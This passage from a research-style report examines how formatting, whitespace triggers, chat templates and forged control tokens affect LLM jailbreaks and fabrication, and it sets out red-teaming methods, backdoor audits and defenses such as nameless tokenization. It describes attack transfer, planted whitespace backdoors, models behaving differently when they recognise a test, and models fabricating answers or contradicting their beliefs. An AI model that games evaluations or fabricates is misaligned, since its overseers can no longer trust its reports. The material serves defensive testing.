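A trigger may not transfer between models even if they share a tokenizer. Vicuna uses Llama 2's tokenizer, and the version that Lin and colleagues tested was built on Llama 2's pretrained weights. The appended space affected only Vicuna, so Llama 2's protection must come from its post-training. The space did transfer between sizes of the same model, raising harmful replies from 1% to 72% in Vicuna-13B and from 12% to 93% in Guanaco-13B. Optimized strings did not transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2, perhaps because a gibberish string exploits details of one set of weights, while the space exploits a pattern in training text that both sizes learned. But Llama 2 also had stronger safety training than Vicuna, which could also explain the difference.

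Shared pre-training helps attacks transfer to some extent. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models fine-tuned from the same version of Llama 2. Using only the original model's activations, a classifier predicted with about 75% accuracy whether an attack would transfer to a fine-tuned version that was not in its training data. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* found that jailbreaks transferred more between models with similar internal representations, and more when the prompt worked strongly on the first model.

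Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside four small open models, with 10,000 optimized strings for each. They calculated a refusal direction v, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. If h is the activation for a request and h′ the activation after adding the string, the string's push away from refusal is

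push = h·v − h′·v.

Strings with a larger push transferred better, and requests that activated the refusal direction less were easier to attack. Similarity in meaning between requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success. Strings from the more resistant Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than strings from Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2. These results all concern refusals, and nobody has shown that a similar measurement predicts which formats make a model fabricate.

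Shared post-training data may matter most for formats that a model has learned to associate with a behavior. Murray and colleagues found that these associations carried over between sizes of Tülu 3 but not to Qwen2, which had different post-training data. Shared data might also explain why Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both deny simple sums, but outsiders cannot check this.

The table groups the tests by what had to transfer: an exact string, a broad type of format, or only the general weakness. The general weakness transfers if a new search on another model also finds a trigger.

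| What had to transfer | Study | Models or tasks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Lin and colleagues | Vicuna and Llama 2 | Space works on one, not on the other |
| Exact string | Zhao and colleagues | 12 judges, 5 datasets | Works widely, but rates vary from 0% to 95% |
| Exact string | Meade and colleagues | 13 open models | Inconsistent, even within a family |
| Exact string | Ball and colleagues | Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 | Works better in one direction |
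| Exact layout | Sclar and colleagues | Three pairs of models | Barely better than chance |
| Type of format | Murray and colleagues | Sizes of Tülu 3; Qwen2 | Persists with shared data, absent without it |
| General weakness | Liang and colleagues | 7 models, searched separately | Rewordings raise errors on all |
| General weakness | Sharma and colleagues | 10 models, searched separately | Some attacks succeed on all |
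| General weakness | Murray and colleagues | 7 models, searched separately | Unwarranted contradictions in all |

Exact strings are therefore unreliable against a model that the attacker has not tested. Broad types of format can transfer better. Usman's required fields worked on models from several companies because they do not depend on how a particular model responds to a token, though they did not work equally well on posts and support tickets.

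The general weakness transfers best but is the least useful to an attacker, who must search for a new trigger for every target. On a closed model, the search might take tens of thousands of prompts that the provider can see, and an update to the model could stop the trigger from working. A developer looking for the same weakness has the weights and can rerun the search on every new version.

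## How red-teaming should cover formatting

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. A fixed test with enough questions can show whether particular format changes make a model dishonest. Showing that nobody could find a harmful format is much harder. A red team attempting this must also search for such formats and, if possible, have access to the training data.

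### Questions and controls

The test should use matched pairs with the same model version, settings and hidden instructions. Otherwise, something other than the format could cause a difference in the replies. Length is hard to hold constant. Mehta padded prompts with whitespace to the same number of characters. That is reasonable for comparing wrappers, but in a test of whitespace, the padding would itself be part of what is tested. It is better to record the token counts and add a control version that is longer by a similar number of ordinary words.

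Some of the questions should have no available answer, so that any specific reply is a fabrication. These should ask about both facts and people's opinions, because Haiku 4.5 never invented a fact about Eliav's fictional places but often invented a public reaction to Usman's posts. A program should write new questions for each test, as Usman's does, so that a model cannot have seen them in training.

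The rest should be answerable controls, which are the same documents with the missing information restored. They reveal when a model avoids fabrication only by declining everything, and when the software is broken. When Usman enforced the JSON form on Gemma 4 E4B, the model returned nothing in 35 of 40 trials. It also returned nothing for posts that had visible replies, so Usman concluded that the model was incompatible with the enforcement software and left it out of the results. Without those controls, a tester might have mistaken the empty outputs for restraint.

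To find out whether a format makes a model contradict what it knows, a red team needs questions that the model reliably answers correctly in the original format. If an answer changes, neutral questions in the new format help the team tell a lie from a mistake.

### What to count

The same reply can be honest on one kind of question and wrong on the other, so the two kinds need separate tallies.

| Reply | No answer available | Answer available |
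|---|---|---|
| Gives a specific answer | Fabrication | Correct, or an error |
| States that the information is missing | Correct | Error (a false denial) |
| Declines to answer or to fill in the form | Refusal | Refusal |
| The program cannot read it | Unparseable | Unparseable |

A single accuracy score would combine these outcomes, counting Haiku's 40 refusals to fill in the required form as failures just like GPT-5.5's 40 fabrications. If only fabrications counted, a model whose every reply crashed the software would score perfectly. Usman calls the downside of refusing by breaking the form the "refusal tax". In the test with posts, GPT-5.5 with escape values was the only combination of model and answer format that produced no fabrications and no broken forms.

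Someone should read the unparseable replies and move each one to the correct row. Dev, Sloan and colleagues found in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) that changing only the layout can sway automated judges too, so it is better to score replies with code or have people check them.

### How many questions

Suppose a model fabricates on 2% of unanswerable questions in its usual format, and the red team wants to notice if another format raises this to 10%. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of questions needed in each format is

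n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.10 are the two rates, p̄ = 0.06 is their average, and z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 come from the two standards. The result is about 137.

Testing 20 formats this way would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if none of them had any effect (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% by 20, which raises z₁ to 3.02 and n to about 262. Detecting smaller effects takes far more questions.

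| Rate in the new format (2% in the old) | Questions, testing one format | Questions per format, testing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 588 | 1,120 |
| 10% | 137 | 262 |
| 20% | 46 | 89 |

The formula treats the two sets of replies as unrelated, but matched pairs use the same questions in both formats, so the test depends on how many questions pass in one format and fail in the other. If every question that fails in the old format also fails in the new one, about 96 pairs are enough to detect the rise from 2% to 10%. If failures in the two formats are unrelated, it takes about 140. A team that doesn't know which to expect should plan for 140.

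These numbers refer to different questions, and repeating a question adds much less information than asking a new one. If k replies to each of n questions have a correlation of ρ within a question, they are worth about

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent replies. Asking 46 questions three times each gives 138 replies, but with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth only 53.

Repetition is still useful because it shows how reliable a failure is. A format that makes the model invent the same answer five times out of five is more useful to an attacker than one that works once in five. Mehta's five replies per question are a reasonable minimum, but the team should decide beforehand how to combine them. When Mehta took the majority answer instead of averaging all replies, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on average, but in one combination of model, test and wrapper it changed by 12.1 points.

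NIST, the US standards institute, describes a more refined analysis in its report AI 800-3. The analysis uses a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that can estimate both how hard each question is and how well a language model does overall. On data from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A format test could include the format as a factor in the regression.

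### Testing the product itself

A red team should test the exact template and answer form that users will meet. The space that Lin and colleagues added worked only at the end of the template, so a test without the template would have missed the attack. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code behaved well until a prompt resembled that code. Haiku's refusals to fill in required forms don't show what would happen in a product whose software enforces the form. The surest check is to compare the token IDs sent in the test with those sent in the product.

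A realistic format also gives the model fewer signs that it is in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability tools indicated that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post argues that Anthropic's wording is too confusing to show how common this awareness is, and criticizes the company for not estimating how it changes behavior. Nobody has shown that formatting contributed to these cases, but an exam-style prompt is an obvious clue and easy to avoid.

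The team should repeat the test whenever the model, the template, the form or the hosting company changes. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), nine countries and the European Union warn that a host may serve a degraded model, for example one with a misconfigured chat template, and that average scores may not reveal the problem. They advise evaluators to record the model version, host, code version and prompt templates for every run. A repeat test should include every format that has caused a failure, plus some new ones, because a developer could train away the known failures and leave similar ones in place.

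### What random testing misses

Sampling formats at random, for instance from a grammar like Sclar and colleagues', shows what ordinary users are likely to encounter. If a fraction q of the formats are triggers, the chance that n random formats include at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A 95% chance of finding one requires 299 formats when q is 1%, and about 30,000 when q is 0.01%.

The team must also notice the trigger when it comes up. Testing each of 299 formats thoroughly enough to detect a rise in the fabrication rate from 2% to 10%, with a correction for 299 comparisons, would take about 372 questions per format, or 111,000 replies in total. A quick screen that asks 10 questions in each format and keeps the formats with at least two fabrications would take only 2,990 replies. It would keep about five harmless formats by chance, and it would almost certainly keep a trigger that causes fabrication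 60% of the time. But it would miss a trigger that raises the rate only to 10% about three times in four.

An attacker won't pick formats at random, so the red team also needs a directed search. It can start from the worst formats in the screen, try every single token at the sensitive positions of an open model, and use a tool like SURF to look for features that a person could describe. The International Network recommends separating the data used to adjust prompts from the data used for the final result, and suggests starting with 70% to 80% of items for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. Separating the data also suits a search for harmful formats, because a team that tests only the worst format on fresh questions doesn't need to correct for all the formats it tried earlier. For such a test, 137 final questions are enough, or 460 to 690 questions in total under the suggested split.

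Neither method is likely to find a planted backdoor. A trigger made of eight characters, each a space, a tab or one of two kinds of line break, is one of 65,536 possible strings. If the model behaves normally on every other string, gradual search would not help, because near misses would look no more promising than the rest.

An audit of the training data has a much better chance, because the trigger has to appear there. The auditor can list every whitespace pattern in the prompts and compare the replies to each pattern with replies overall. Suppose a rare run of spaces appears in 260 of a million prompts, and 250 of those replies, or 96%, begin by denying something. If only 2% of all replies do so, the pattern stands out. The supplier could hide it by adding the same spaces to many harmless examples, but this would probably weaken the trigger, as correct examples weakened Tülu 3's false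 denials. The audit has to count the actual characters instead of relying on verbal descriptions like TURF's. Customers of a closed model cannot run this audit and depend on the developer to do it.

### Remedies and the attackers they stop

No single remedy covers everyone who can influence the format.

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Escape values | Accidents in a developer's answer form | Models that ignore them; a developer who wants false entries |
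| Refusals that software can read | The same accidents, without crashing the product | Models that do not recognize missing evidence |
| Normalizing whitespace | Users and document writers who add odd spaces or invisible characters | Ordinary layouts; changes to the template |
| Blocking forged control tokens | Users and document writers who type real turn markers | Imitation markers; plain instructions |
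| Balancing training data | Accidental links and many planted ones | Links that nobody looks for |

Escape values are easy to add, but they can make a model decline questions it could answer, and most open models in Usman's tests ignored them. Usman proposes a program that flags every required field with a closed list and no escape value. It would have missed cases in which several small models fabricated every time in prose or in forms with escape values, although Usman writes that it would have caught every case of 100% fabrication in the study. The check is still worth running because it takes almost no effort and would have flagged the forms in which GPT-5.5 invented a mood.

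A refusal that software can read, like the one Opus 4.8 devised for the support tickets, lets the model decline to complete the form at all. A developer could allow this by accepting either the completed form or a short refusal object. If the software enforces the format, its rules must permit both. Usman suggests that laboratories train models to reply this way but did not test a form that offered the choice. Small models might use a refusal object more readily than escape values in single fields, judging by Moon's results with "I abstain". They might also use it too often. The developer has to write code to handle a second kind of reply, and an attacker who cannot make the model lie could try to make it refuse.

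Normalizing whitespace means replacing every run of spaces, tabs or line breaks with a standard form before the model reads it. An attacker then has far fewer formats to choose from. The team must test the standard format, because if it is harmful, every user will receive it. The main drawback is that normalizing can damage text in which spacing matters, such as Python code and tables. Some languages also need invisible characters for correct spelling, so some products can't delete them all. Cleaning the user's message also doesn't remove a space that the template adds afterwards. To catch that, the developer should compare the finished template with a trusted copy.

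Providers of closed models can also stop developers from writing the first characters of a reply, an option that Lin and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, this option is not generally available to outside users for Claude Opus 4.6 or any newer model. Without it, developers lose a convenient way to start a reply in the right format.

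Developers can balance training data by adding examples that pair the suspicious format with correct answers, or by removing examples that pair it with false ones. Both methods helped in Murray and colleagues' experiments, but developers have to know which association to look for and then retrain the model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ordinary safety fine-tuning made models more dependent on the template. Varying the template during safety training might reduce that dependence.

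### Blocking forged control tokens

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published the most thorough defense against forged turn markers. An ordinary tokenizer checks the whole prompt against a single table of control tokens, so it cannot distinguish a marker the template inserted from one a user typed.

Nameless tokenization separates markers typed in a message from the template's own markers. It processes all message content with a copy of the tokenizer that has an empty control token table, so a typed marker becomes ordinary text tokens. The software writes the template's markers directly as control token numbers. No message can therefore produce a control token, however the attacker spells it, and the message reaches the model with its characters unchanged. The model needs no new training.

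The method changed nothing on prompts without attacks, where the tokens were identical to the usual ones. Yang and colleagues tested it on five open models against three filters: one deletes typed markers, one replaces them with a placeholder, and one swaps their characters for look-alikes. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of attacks in which the model followed an injected instruction, so lower is better. The last row gives accuracy on tasks such as copying or counting markers in a text, so higher is better.

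| | No defense | Delete | Placeholder | Look-alikes | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged user turn | 99.9 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Forged system message | 46.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 7.4 |
| Handling text that contains markers | 8.5 | 2.2 | 23.0 | 24.1 | 59.9 |

Nameless tokenization barely helps against a forged user turn. The text still looks like a turn boundary to the model, and none of the defenses made misspelled imitations less effective. Forged system messages even became more effective, because the instruction now sits inside the user's turn, which the model is about to answer. Nameless tokenization clearly helps only against forged tool results, but this row covers just the two models whose templates have a role for tools, and nearly all of the improvement came from one of them, Qwen3.8-27B.

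Nameless tokenization works better when the system message also tells the model to treat the user's text as data. With that instruction, it lowered the success rate of forged user turns from 98.3% to 50.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral 3 8B. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, nearly every attack still succeeded. Deleting the markers worked better on Ministral, where only 0.7% of attacks succeeded, but it ruins any message that legitimately discusses markers, such as a programmer's question about a log file.

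Blocking the tokens is worthwhile because it has few drawbacks, but it is only one layer of protection. In a separate comparison, a model built to keep instructions and data apart stopped almost every attack, but its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 11.4 points lower. The injected instructions were only to print a code, so the results measure obedience and not fabrication. Nameless tokenization also would not address stray spaces, which are not control tokens.

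### Current testing practice

Official guidance covers many of the methods that a format test needs, but does not recommend the test itself. The International Network's document recommends repeated trials, statistical power calculations, human checks on automated judges and, for risk assessments, worst-case statistics. But it deals mainly with what models can do, and leaves out red-teaming and tests of how models tend to behave. It says evaluators may adapt the format to a model or keep it fixed for a fair comparison, and should stay close to real use. It does not recommend repeating a test in several formats and reporting the spread. That is understandable for capability tests, which often look for a model's best performance, but an honesty test has to look for the formats in which the model performs worst.

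NIST opened a draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, for public comment in January 2026. It announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it also said it expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

Anthropic published detailed honesty results for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. One test, run without web access, separately counts correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions on factual questions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. On the MASK benchmark, Mythos 5.1 contradicted its own beliefs more often than other recent Claude models, mainly when a system prompt steered it to do so. An automated audit of about 4,100 investigations per model checked for invented file contents and false claims of finished work, among other things.

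Anthropic does not mention varying the layout or answer format in the card's section on honesty or in its descriptions of how the audit measures dishonesty. The audit scores how consistently a model behaves when the same or a similar scenario is repeated, but that score does not compare the same scenario across formats. The factual test would be easy to extend because it already separates abstentions from wrong answers. Anthropic could run the same questions in prose, in JSON that allows null, and in JSON that does not, and publish the three sets of counts side by side. To measure fabrication, it would also have to add questions that have no answer.
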